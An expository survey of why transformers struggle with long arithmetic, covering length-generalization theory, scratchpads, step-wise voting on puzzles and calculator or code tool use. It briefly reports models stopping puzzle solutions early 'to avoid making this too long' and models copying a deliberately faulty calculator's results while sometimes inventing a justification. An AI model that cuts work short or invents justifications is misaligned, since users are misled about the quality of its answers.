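*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate such a bound for C-RASP in general. If one could, we could decide whether two programs always agree by running both on every string up to the bound. But a C-RASP program can check whether the numbers of different letters in a string satisfy equations such as $x \cdot y = z$. Deciding whether such a program accepts at least one string therefore means deciding whether a system of equations has a solution in whole numbers, and the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem is that no algorithm can do this for every system.

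The result holds even for programs with two levels of counting, where one count depends on the result of another. In the worst case, the necessary training length grows faster than any computable function. Individual tasks may need a far shorter one, and programs with one level of counting have a computable bound.

Yang and colleagues showed that transformers that use fixed precision throughout match C-RASP+, a fragment that can add counts but not subtract them, and so cannot test whether a string has more a's than b's. The necessary training length for these transformers is also bounded. It is at most exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need inputs that long.

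*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the upper bound on the number of examples this requires from doubly exponential to exponential in program size. Some of the necessary strings are very long but repetitive, so they can be written briefly, for example as "a, repeated 1,000 times". In this compressed form, their length needs to grow only polynomially with program size, which gives the exponential bound.

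This helps to explain why transformers fail to generalize even on small versions of parity, although a C-RASP program can solve them. If a string can contain at most $2k$ a's, the program can check whether the count is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to $2k$. This amounts to a lookup table with $k+1$ entries, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in $k$. Transformers generalize well when testing whether there are more than $k$ a's, which takes a program whose size grows only with the number of digits in $k$. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that parity needs this many examples.

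The length of the training examples can matter more than their number. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) studied tasks such as deciding whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. Only about 3 in a million random strings of length 15 contain every letter, compared with about 60% of strings of length 50. Short strings therefore provide almost no information about what to do when the last missing letter appears.

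For fixed-precision transformers trained on $N$ random strings of up to $K$ tokens, they proved that, with high probability, the error rate on longer random strings is at most

$$\frac{\rho B}{N\,a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Bin}\!\left(K, \tfrac{1}{s}\right) \ge C\right].$$

Here $s$ is the number of different tokens, $\rho = s/(s-1)$, and $B$ depends on the complexity of the networks and the required confidence. $C$ is a length at which all the relevant behaviour can appear, and $a(K)$ is the probability that an event of probability $1/s$ occurs at least $C$ times in $K$ tries. With $s = 2$ and $C = 10$, $a(K)$ is about 0.001 for $K = 10$ and 0.59 for $K = 20$. Doubling $K$ from 10 to 20 therefore reduces the number of examples needed for the same bound by a factor of about 600. Increasing $K$ to 30 raises $a(K)$ only to 0.98, so the benefit soon levels off.

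Experiments with ordinary training showed the same pattern, although Henry and colleagues kept only runs with perfect training accuracy. The constants in the bound are too large to give realistic numbers for actual models.

### Written steps and the limit of TC0

Under standard assumptions about precision, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC0 in one forward pass. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using majority gates, which test whether most of their inputs are 1. In principle, a transformer can overcome this limit by writing intermediate steps. With enough steps, it can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on short chains of thought would produce weights that work on longer ones.

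Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that the limit returns when generalization must be reliable. If a C-RASP program with position conditions can write the chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem, that problem is in TC0. For problems outside TC0, the idealised learner therefore fails at infinitely many training lengths if the test inputs are long enough compared with the training inputs. This holds for a finite set of tokens and standard positional encodings. Researchers believe that tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements and evaluating nested logical formulas are both outside TC0.

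The obstacles to handling longer inputs are copying and finding the latest value. A Turing machine can return to cells on its tape and overwrite them, so a chain of thought that simulates it has to find each cell's current value in a record that may include many older ones.

Kraus and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every cell its own marker, called a signpost token, and recording a cell only when its value changes, with both the old and the new value. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the record shows 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. There have been two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the cell now contains 1. As with the lamp, the network can count the changes instead of having to find the last one.

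With these changes, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on longer inputs. The chain grows in proportion to the machine's running time plus the input length. The number of different markers must also grow with the input, but a model with a context window of $N$ tokens needs only about $N/2$.

Experiments with small transformers trained on inputs up to length 30 partly confirmed this. On parity, recording changes let the models generalize to length 60, while the usual written steps failed. On rearrangements of five objects, markers let them generalize to about 1.7 times the training length, and combining markers with recorded changes improved the results further. These results come from the best three random seeds for each format, chosen using validation data that included longer inputs.

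### What the theory explains about arithmetic

Addition, multiplication and parity are all in TC0, so the TC0 limit can't explain why transformers fail at them, with or without written steps. A problem in TC0 has a suitable circuit for each input length, but the circuits can differ between lengths. Length generalization requires the same weights to work at every length.

C-RASP provides a better explanation. Huang and colleagues proved that the limit transformers in their theorem cannot add numbers of unlimited length or copy arbitrary strings. Attention in these transformers depends on which tokens are present, and it can use position only through regular patterns and nearby positions. They can therefore process the second half of an input using a summary of the first half that grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

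That summary is too small for addition. Adding 0 to a number copies it, and to copy a random $N$-digit number, the network must pass on about $3.3N$ bits. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 digits adds about 3,300 bits to this requirement but only a constant amount to what the summary can hold, so the summary cannot hold the whole number beyond some length. Multiplying by 1 also copies a number, so the same argument applies to multiplication.

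The argument applies to any digit order, so reversing the digits cannot be enough for inputs of unlimited length. Index hints and column numbers add the missing label for each column, so the number of labels grows with the length of the sum. Kraus and colleagues describe their signpost tokens as a generalized form of index hints and offer their theorem as a reason hints help. The theorem also covers addition and multiplication with written steps, since a Turing machine can do both.

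Transformers can extend to somewhat longer inputs even without labels. Yang and colleagues cite 2021 experiments on models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, but training on 30-digit numbers allowed some generalization to 60 digits. Beyond a certain point, more data made little difference.

The theory doesn't explain errors at the training length. A maximum length makes the number of possible inputs finite, so a large enough C-RASP program could list every case. The theory therefore doesn't explain why small transformers fail to learn four-digit multiplication from answers alone.

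### From the idealised learner to gradient descent

Huang and colleagues' learner is trained on every input up to the training length and finds nearly the simplest solution that fits them all perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on a sample of inputs, and it can get stuck. It also doesn't explicitly measure $\mathcal{R}$. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights tend to keep the position penalty small in wide networks, so ordinary training may share some of the learner's bias toward simple solutions.

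Henry and colleagues use a different learner, which draws random weights until they fit the training data. This favours functions that many weight settings produce. They consider it an imperfect stand-in for gradient descent. In their experiments, more complex tasks needed more examples and longer ones, as predicted, but the size of the trained network mattered less than the bound suggests.

Yang and colleagues point out that if no bound exists even with complete data and perfect optimisation, ordinary training cannot have a general bound either. Gradient descent can still learn particular tasks from short inputs. The positive theorems are harder to apply to gradient descent, because training may never find a suitable program even if one exists. The theory also leaves out the random starting weights, which alone can strongly affect how far a transformer extends addition to longer inputs.

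## Writing out the intermediate steps

A transformer that answers a long sum directly has to resolve every carry within a fixed number of layers. If it writes intermediate steps first, it gets another forward pass for each token. It also doesn't need to hold partial results internally, because it can use attention to read them back from the text. Researchers call such steps a chain of thought, or a scratchpad when the model is trained to write them in a set format.

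### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to write out column addition before giving the answer. In their format, the working for 147 + 255 is:

```
1 4 7 + 2 5 5 , C: 0
1 4 + 2 5 , 2 C: 1
1 + 2 , 0 2 C: 1
, 4 0 2 C: 0
0 4 0 2
```

Each line has the digits still to be added, then the answer digits so far, then the carry after "C:". To work out the new digit and carry in the second line, the model needs only the 7, the 5 and the carry of 0 from the line above. This calculation stays the same size however long the numbers are.

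Writing a result down also removes small inaccuracies. A network's internal values are approximate, but once it has written the carry as the token 1, the next pass starts from exactly 1. But if it writes 0 by mistake, all the later steps build on the error.

Nye and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of one to eight digits. Models with scratchpads learned to add these numbers once they were above a certain size, while models without them failed at every size. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, models without scratchpads failed completely, and larger models with scratchpads were more accurate than smaller ones.

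Scratchpads did not help on every task. When the group trained a model on only 374 programming tasks and asked it to predict what a program would output, it got 5% right when it traced the program line by line and 10% when it answered directly.

### Turing Programs

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, designed a scratchpad around copying. A Turing machine changes at most one cell of its tape at each step, so each state of the tape is almost a copy of the last. In a Turing Program, each line is likewise a slightly edited copy of the line before. For 147 + 255, the lines are:

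```
147+255
14h+25f (1,2)
1e+2f (1,02)
b+c (0,402)
402
```

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the two digits being added, here h and f for 7 and 5. The brackets contain the carry and the answer so far. Each new line drops the pair of digits just added, marks the next pair and updates the brackets.

The group trained transformers with 150 million parameters on numbers of 2 to 50 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. At 100 digits, accuracy was 98% for addition, 97.1% for multiplication by a one-digit number and 96.8% for multiplication by a three-digit number. The addition results varied considerably across five sets of starting weights, though less than in earlier work.

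The models used a positional encoding that lets some attention heads see only the nearest few tokens and gives the others no position information. This suits copying by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier in the text and writing whatever followed them there. Hou and colleagues proved that a short program using this method can simulate a Turing machine for many steps if no group of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the input. Groups of six digits rarely repeat within a random 100-digit number, but a number of all 1s repeats the same group throughout. The tests used random digits, so they rarely included this difficult case.

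Hou and colleagues also trained models on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The models predicted a single step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. The researchers acknowledge that errors might build up if a model ran a machine for many steps.

The working is also long because each line repeats most of the previous one. A 100-digit sum takes roughly 15,000 tokens, and doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples this. If a single wrong token makes the answer wrong, 98% accuracy at 100 digits requires an error rate of about one token in 750,000. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that nothing in a scratchpad checks whether each step follows from the last.

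### How small errors add up

If errors are independent, as in the model of close carries, and each step is right with probability $p$, a model completes $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
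|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 |

On a test of single steps, these two models would score 99.9% and 99.99%, but the second can work reliably for ten times as long as the first. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests therefore make progress look slower than it is on long tasks.

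Researchers measured how long language models can carry out a procedure when the prompt supplies everything they need. The prompt paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. The researchers then named one word at a time, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost always right on the first word, but within 15 words it had more than a 50% chance of having made a mistake.

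Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on, so the formula with a constant $p$ is too optimistic. One cause was the model's own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at step 100. The models made more mistakes as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

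Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would mean about one error per 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one per 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. They note that a sum can be split into parts and added in any order, so tasks whose steps must be done in order may be harder.

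### Voting on every step

Asking a model the same question several times can correct occasional errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this to every step of the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a resting place. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

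For each move, their system asked the model repeatedly until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose that the right answer comes up with probability $p$ and that all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer $k$ ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong swapped, that puts the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The mirror image is less likely by a factor of $((1-p)/p)^k$, so the right answer wins with probability

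$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution:

| Required lead $k$ | 1 error in 100 votes | 1 error in 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

If a model errs on one step in 100, each extra vote by which the winning answer must lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting on complete solutions would not work, because even a model that errs on one step in 1,000 would practically never produce a correct million-step solution.

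Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. Each request contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The model therefore never saw a long history of its own answers. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

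It also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Without these checks, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Even with the checks, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

### When the errors are shared

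Voting fails when a model usually makes the same mistake, and more votes make the result worse. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and a single wrong answer comes up the rest of the time, the right answer wins 23% of the time when voting stops at a lead of three, and 12% when it stops at a lead of five.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, where red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding into an empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. With $n$ checkers of each colour, the puzzle takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. The researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the best strategy and asked it for one move at a time. The table shows how often the model solved the whole puzzle.

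| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Single answers | Voting, lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting worked on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves but failed on a Checkers Jumping puzzle of 195. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move tested. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few.

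The model usually chose the right move but copied the board incorrectly. In a long row of red checkers, o4-mini left one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé link this to transformers' known weakness in copying long runs of the same symbol. Each disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number, which avoids the problem. They suggest numbering the checkers too, which would work like index hints in addition, but did not test this.

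Their own method, LEAD, accepts a move at once if all the initial votes agree. Otherwise it asks the model for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then tallies the answers for the disputed move. This helps because a model that gets a move wrong when it starts from a position may get it right when it reaches that position from an earlier one. For 13 checkers, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

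### The Illusion of Thinking

Both puzzles became well-known tests through a dispute that began in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. The other two were River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present, and Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

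Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, they also wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left in their budget. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, since following a method should take less computation than finding one, and concluded that the models have limits in exact computation.

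*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called the rebuttal a joke full of errors, but other researchers have since examined its main objections.

One objection was that limits on output length might explain the failures. At about 10 tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Models also sometimes stopped early, writing that they did so "to avoid making this too long". In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that the first wrong move for 10 disks usually came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves, which a length limit cannot explain.

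Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Meyerson and colleagues' later success is consistent with this result because they supplied a strategy, asked for a single move at a time and used voting.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original tests counted these puzzles as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles, but noted that most models had already failed at three pairs, where 11 moves are enough. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or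 five pairs and a boat for three.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. A correct program shows that a model can state the method, but the Apple group wanted to know whether it could carry the method out. Sinha and colleagues, like Pushkin and Abbé, therefore describe the long-puzzle failures as failures of execution, not of planning.

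### What a sudden collapse means

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended the tests to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). Accuracy again fell sharply, often by more than 50%, once the puzzles passed a certain size. They argue that a model using a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse indicates that it is using heuristics.

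That inference is weak for the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that follows the right method but has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of error on each move would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. Its accuracy would collapse even though its method and its error rate per move stayed the same.

A constant error rate does not fit the Apple results either. An error rate high enough to cause a first mistake within about 100 moves would also spoil roughly a fifth or more of the 31-move solutions for five disks, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all of those. Its first mistake also came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. The model therefore made individual moves less reliably on larger puzzles, even near the start. When Meyerson and colleagues asked for one move at a time,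 the error rate hardly changed with the number of disks, so much of the difficulty seems to come from producing the whole solution in one reply.

Accuracy drops similarly on puzzles that require a search for the solution. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved all five normal puzzles but none of the five hard ones in each of four types (Tents, Light Up, Keen and Dominosa). From normal to hard puzzles, its average reply grew from about 14,000 tokens to 40,000 on Keen but shrank from 40,000 to 22,000 on Dominosa.

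These results come from models older than those in the October 2026 arithmetic comparison, so they don't show where the newest models fail. Where a model fails also depends on the method. GPT-5.2 with LEAD solved Checkers Jumping with 17 checkers of each colour, a 323-move puzzle, in 80% of runs.

### Matching fragments of past computations

Before the puzzle dispute, Dziri, Lu and colleagues had concluded in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that transformers may match fragments of computations seen in training instead of learning a general method. They broke problems down into graphs of intermediate results and counted how often each part of the calculation had appeared in the training data. The parts of problems the model solved had appeared more often than the parts of problems it got wrong.

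Shojaee and colleagues similarly suggested that the models failed early on River Crossing because the web has few examples with more pairs.

However, a correlation with familiar fragments is hard to interpret. The column method for addition also consists of fragments, the 200 possible column cases, and a network can learn it only if training covers them. Common fragments may also be inherently easier. A general method, unlike fragment matching, still combines the fragments correctly in arrangements the model has never seen.

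Models have improved greatly on that test. Hou and colleagues cite *Faith and Fate* for the finding that GPT-3 struggled with three-digit multiplication even after extra training. In the October 2026 comparison, four models each got all 20 of their 20-digit products right. There are roughly $10^{40}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so the models cannot have memorised the products, although every single-digit product used in the calculations is familiar. They must have combined familiar steps in new ways over long calculations, but 20 correct answers do not show that they would do so for every pair.

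## Calling a calculator or running code

Reasoning models can work through long calculations in writing, but *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that they use 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. A calculator or a short program gives the result almost at once. To use one, a language model turns the question into an expression or a program, the tool evaluates it exactly, and the model includes the result in its answer.

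GitHub Next's *GPT-4 with Calc* justifies this division of labour by observing that language models are weak at numeric calculation but good at writing code for it. It gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise, in which a generated comparison of two companies treats a 2% increase as larger than a 28% increase.

Early systems learned to call tools from hand-labelled examples. Program of Thoughts (2022) and PAL (program-aided language models, 2023) instead had a model write its solution as code for an interpreter to run. Toolformer (2023) removed the need for hand labelling. According to *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025), the model inserts tool calls into its own training text, and training keeps those whose results make the text easier to predict. Later systems such as ReTool used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Assistants such as ChatGPT and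 Gemini now have built-in tools for running code.

### The steps that can still fail

Suppose that a theatre sells 147 tickets on Saturday and 255 on Sunday, at $12 each. The right expression is (147 + 255) × 12, which equals 4,824. Even with a perfect calculator, a model can go wrong in four places:

| Step | Example of a failure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to call the tool | Answers directly and misses a carry in 147 + 255 | 3,624 |
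| Writing the expression | 147 + 255 × 12 | 3,207 |
| Copying the operands | (174 + 255) × 12 | 5,148 |
| Copying the result | Swaps the last two digits of 4,824 | 4,842 |

With the wrong expression or operands, the calculator gives an exact answer to a different question.

Let $C$ mean that the model calls the tool, $E$ that it writes the right form of expression, $O$ that it copies the operands correctly and $R$ that it copies the result correctly. If the tool is exact, the probability that all four steps succeed is

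$$P(C)\,P(E\mid C)\,P(O\mid C,E)\,P(R\mid C,E,O).$$

Each factor after the first is a step's success rate given that the earlier steps succeeded, so the formula doesn't assume that errors are independent. With rates of 98%, 95%, 99% and 99%, the product is 91.2%. If the model correctly answers half of the 2% of questions on which it doesn't call the tool, its accuracy rises to 92.2%. Raising the second rate from 95% to 99% would add almost four points, while a better calculator would not help.

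Mohsenvand measured some of these rates for a version of Sketchpad that works as a tool. The model writes a short program, text generation pauses, and the system inserts the result into the reply. On new phrasings, the model called the tool in 98.9% of the cases that needed it. It wrote the correct computation for 98.3% of expressions embedded in prose, 96.7% of equations and 92.8% of word problems. The last figure is a share of all the word problems, so it covers deciding to call the tool, writing the expression and copying the operands. About 7% of word problems therefore went wrong before the calculation, where exact arithmetic could not help.

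In the addition test by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually computed the sum with a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the tool's answer.

Copying is easy for short numbers but riskier for long ones. To add two 100-digit numbers, the model copies 200 digits into the script and about 100 digits of the result into its answer. If it miscopies one digit in 10,000, independently each time, about 3% of its answers will be wrong. Repeated digits also make copying harder for transformers.

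Models that run code make very few errors on shorter calculations. *OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó et al., 2024) tested GPT-4o on nine operations, including arithmetic with seven-digit numbers, square roots and logarithms. With code, it got 3 of 1,800 problems wrong, one subtraction and two multiplications. Without code, it averaged 39.5% accuracy and got none of the seven-digit products right. But on a set of mathematics benchmarks, mostly word problems, code did not improve GPT-4o's average score. Most of those problems need only simple arithmetic, so the difficulty lies in working out what to calculate.

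### When models call a tool

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested whether models call a calculator when it would help. They ran each model without the calculator, then required it to call the calculator, and then let it choose. One task had 1,000 products of two to seven factors, each with up to four digits. Another, GSM-Hard, had 1,319 grade-school word problems with the usual small numbers replaced by large ones. The table shows what six open-weight models did when they could choose.

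| Model | Products: calls | Products: correct | Word problems: calls | Word problems: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 100% | 31% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97% | 100% | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 100% | 100% | 56% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 11% | 29% | 5% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 0% | 97% | 2% |

With the same calculator available for both tasks, the first four models got nearly every product right but solved only 56% to 65% of the word problems. The limit of 512 tokens per reply may explain part of the gap, since it leaves little room for reasoning.

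Mistral's main fault was failing to call the calculator. On a third task, squaring numbers of 4 to 40 digits, the calculator would have corrected 656 of Mistral's answers, but the model did not call it for 305 of those. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, called the calculator for all 1,000 squares and got every one wrong. On the word problems, requiring calls corrected 10 of Llama's answers but made 219 correct ones wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a failure to use the tool or its output properly.

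Many calls brought no benefit. In one example from *SMART* (2025), a model runs code for 30 × 40 / 2 "to ensure accuracy". In another, a call fails because the program uses Python's rounding-up function without importing it. *SMART* also found that large models such as GPT-4o sometimes fail to call a tool when they need one. When a calculator is exact and takes little compute, skipping a needed call can lead to a wrong answer, while a needless call mostly wastes time.

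Reasoning models tend to run code more often than other models. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that, on mathematics problems chosen to encourage running code, Claude Opus 4 did so on 99.8% of them and GPT-5 on 73.7%. It warns that models may then present a program's output in place of a derivation. Checking many cases numerically can suggest the right answer without proving it.

A model's internal activity often shows whether it needs a tool, even when its behaviour does not. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a simple classifier that reads this activity scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Similar classifiers trained by Wu and colleagues usually predicted the need for a tool better than the models' own statements did. Letting the classifiers decide when to call a tool did not always help. Mistral's accuracy on the word problems fell from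 51% to 43%, because a model that needs help may still use the tool badly.

A calculator also cannot supply missing information. If the theatre question left out the ticket price, the model should ask for it. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether models call a tool, ask a follow-up question or state that the available tools cannot answer the question. The leading models of the time had considerable room for improvement.

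### When the tool and the model disagree

Models may ignore a correct result from a tool. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models trained to mix reasoning with Python code. They used a language model to review more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the written reasoning contradicted the program's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its reasoning. For every model and test they examined, the model ignored a correct output in at least 15% of the wrong solutions.

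One such problem asks for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model kept the 18 it had reached by reasoning. (18 is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the horizontal axis.)

Earlier work had found the opposite tendency. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave models a calculator that deliberately returned wrong results. The models tended to copy these results, sometimes inventing a justification, and were far less accurate than without a tool. *ToolGate* (2026) found a milder version of this tendency in a model that uses tools to examine images. In 309 cases, the model had the right answer before the call and the tool's output was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%).

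These findings are compatible because the experiments differ. The models in the 2026 mathematics study had often reasoned at length before they saw the program's output. The percentages also cover only their wrong answers, so they are weak evidence of how often the models reject a correct result overall. The broken-calculator study tested older models in a situation that almost never occurs with real calculators.

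Always trusting the tool would not be a good rule either. A working calculator is right about the expression it receives, so a disagreement means that either the expression or the model's reasoning is wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to judge the code. They took the highest probability that the model gave to any token at each position in the code, and combined these $n$ values into a confidence score:

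$$\mathcal{C} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

The system scored how confidently the model wrote its code. If the score was above a set threshold, the system prompted the model to accept the result. If it was below, the system prompted the model to reconsider both its reasoning and its code. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. Code based on a misreading of the question can still pass if the model wrote it confidently.

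### Calculators inside the network

OccamLLM connects a calculator directly to Llama 3, so the model doesn't have to write a call to it. Dugan and colleagues left the language model's weights unchanged and trained two small networks that take its internal activity as input. One selects an operation, and the other determines at each token whether the output comes from the calculator or the language model. An ordinary program finds the most recent numbers in the text and passes them to the calculator.

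The system made no errors on 9,000 single operations, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1 in 3,000. It produced its answer in the first forward pass, while GPT-4o with code used more than 54 tokens on average. It also avoids the security risk of running model-written code.

The standard version can perform only one operation at a time, so it cannot evaluate 3 + 5 + 7 in a single step. Dugan and colleagues trained it to leave such expressions to the language model. The switch between the two sometimes activated at the wrong time, and on two sets of word problems the smaller version did noticeably worse than plain Llama 3. The language model also sometimes added extra digits to a correct result, until the researchers inserted line breaks and a full stop after the result. A version that can combine operations correctly evaluated 99.9% of expressions with one operation, 98.2%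 with two and 96.1% with three. The calculator is exact, so these errors probably come from selecting the wrong operations.

Dietz and Klakow placed their calculator after the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B. One trained component extracts the operation and the digits from the model's internal activity, the calculator computes the result, and another trained component feeds it back into the network. The system correctly solved 98% to 99% of problems with numbers of up to five digits. It still made errors despite the exact calculation because the network had to learn to read the operands and write the answer. Accuracy was slightly lower on division, which Dietz and Klakow attribute to a difference in distribution between the test and training numbers. The calculator also only accepts numbers up to a fixed size.

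In *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, Videla likewise read the operation and operands from the internal activity of an unchanged Llama model, but says this did not make the model an exact calculator.

Built-in calculators are faster than written code, but they support only a fixed list of operations. Code can also express loops, conditions and calculations of any length.

### Whether unaided arithmetic still matters

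One view is that tools make a model's own arithmetic unimportant. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues note that code solves several benchmark tasks with 100% success, and they doubt that larger models will overcome the limits of reasoning in text. In *When extended reasoning fails*, a 2026 conference presentation, models scored 76% to 94% on eight tasks when they delegated work to tools and 17% to 42% when they reasoned unaided. Asking them to reason for longer added less than one point. The eight included software and web tasks as well as calculation, so the gap does not measure arithmetic alone. The newest reasoning models have become much better at long sums and products without tools.

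Bie and colleagues accept that tools can probably fix errors in addition. But they object that nobody can anticipate every such weakness, so correcting each one by hand is unlikely to produce a reliable general-purpose system. On this view, a model that calls a tool must still be exact in the steps before and after the call.

For a bare calculation, the evidence favours tools, since so few errors remain. For questions in ordinary language, it favours the second view, because the models that got every product right with a calculator still failed on more than a third of the word problems. Sketchpad also shows that learning to use a tool can lower a model's performance. On 1,069 new grade-school problems, its tool-using version scored 5.8 points below the original model. It did worse both when it called the tool and when it answered directly, so Mohsenvand attributes the loss to weaker multi-step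 reasoning.

Ordinary software can take over some of the remaining steps. A program can read long numbers from a file and print its result directly into the reply, so the model doesn't have to copy the numbers or the result. Choosing the right expression is harder to hand over to software because it depends on understanding the question.

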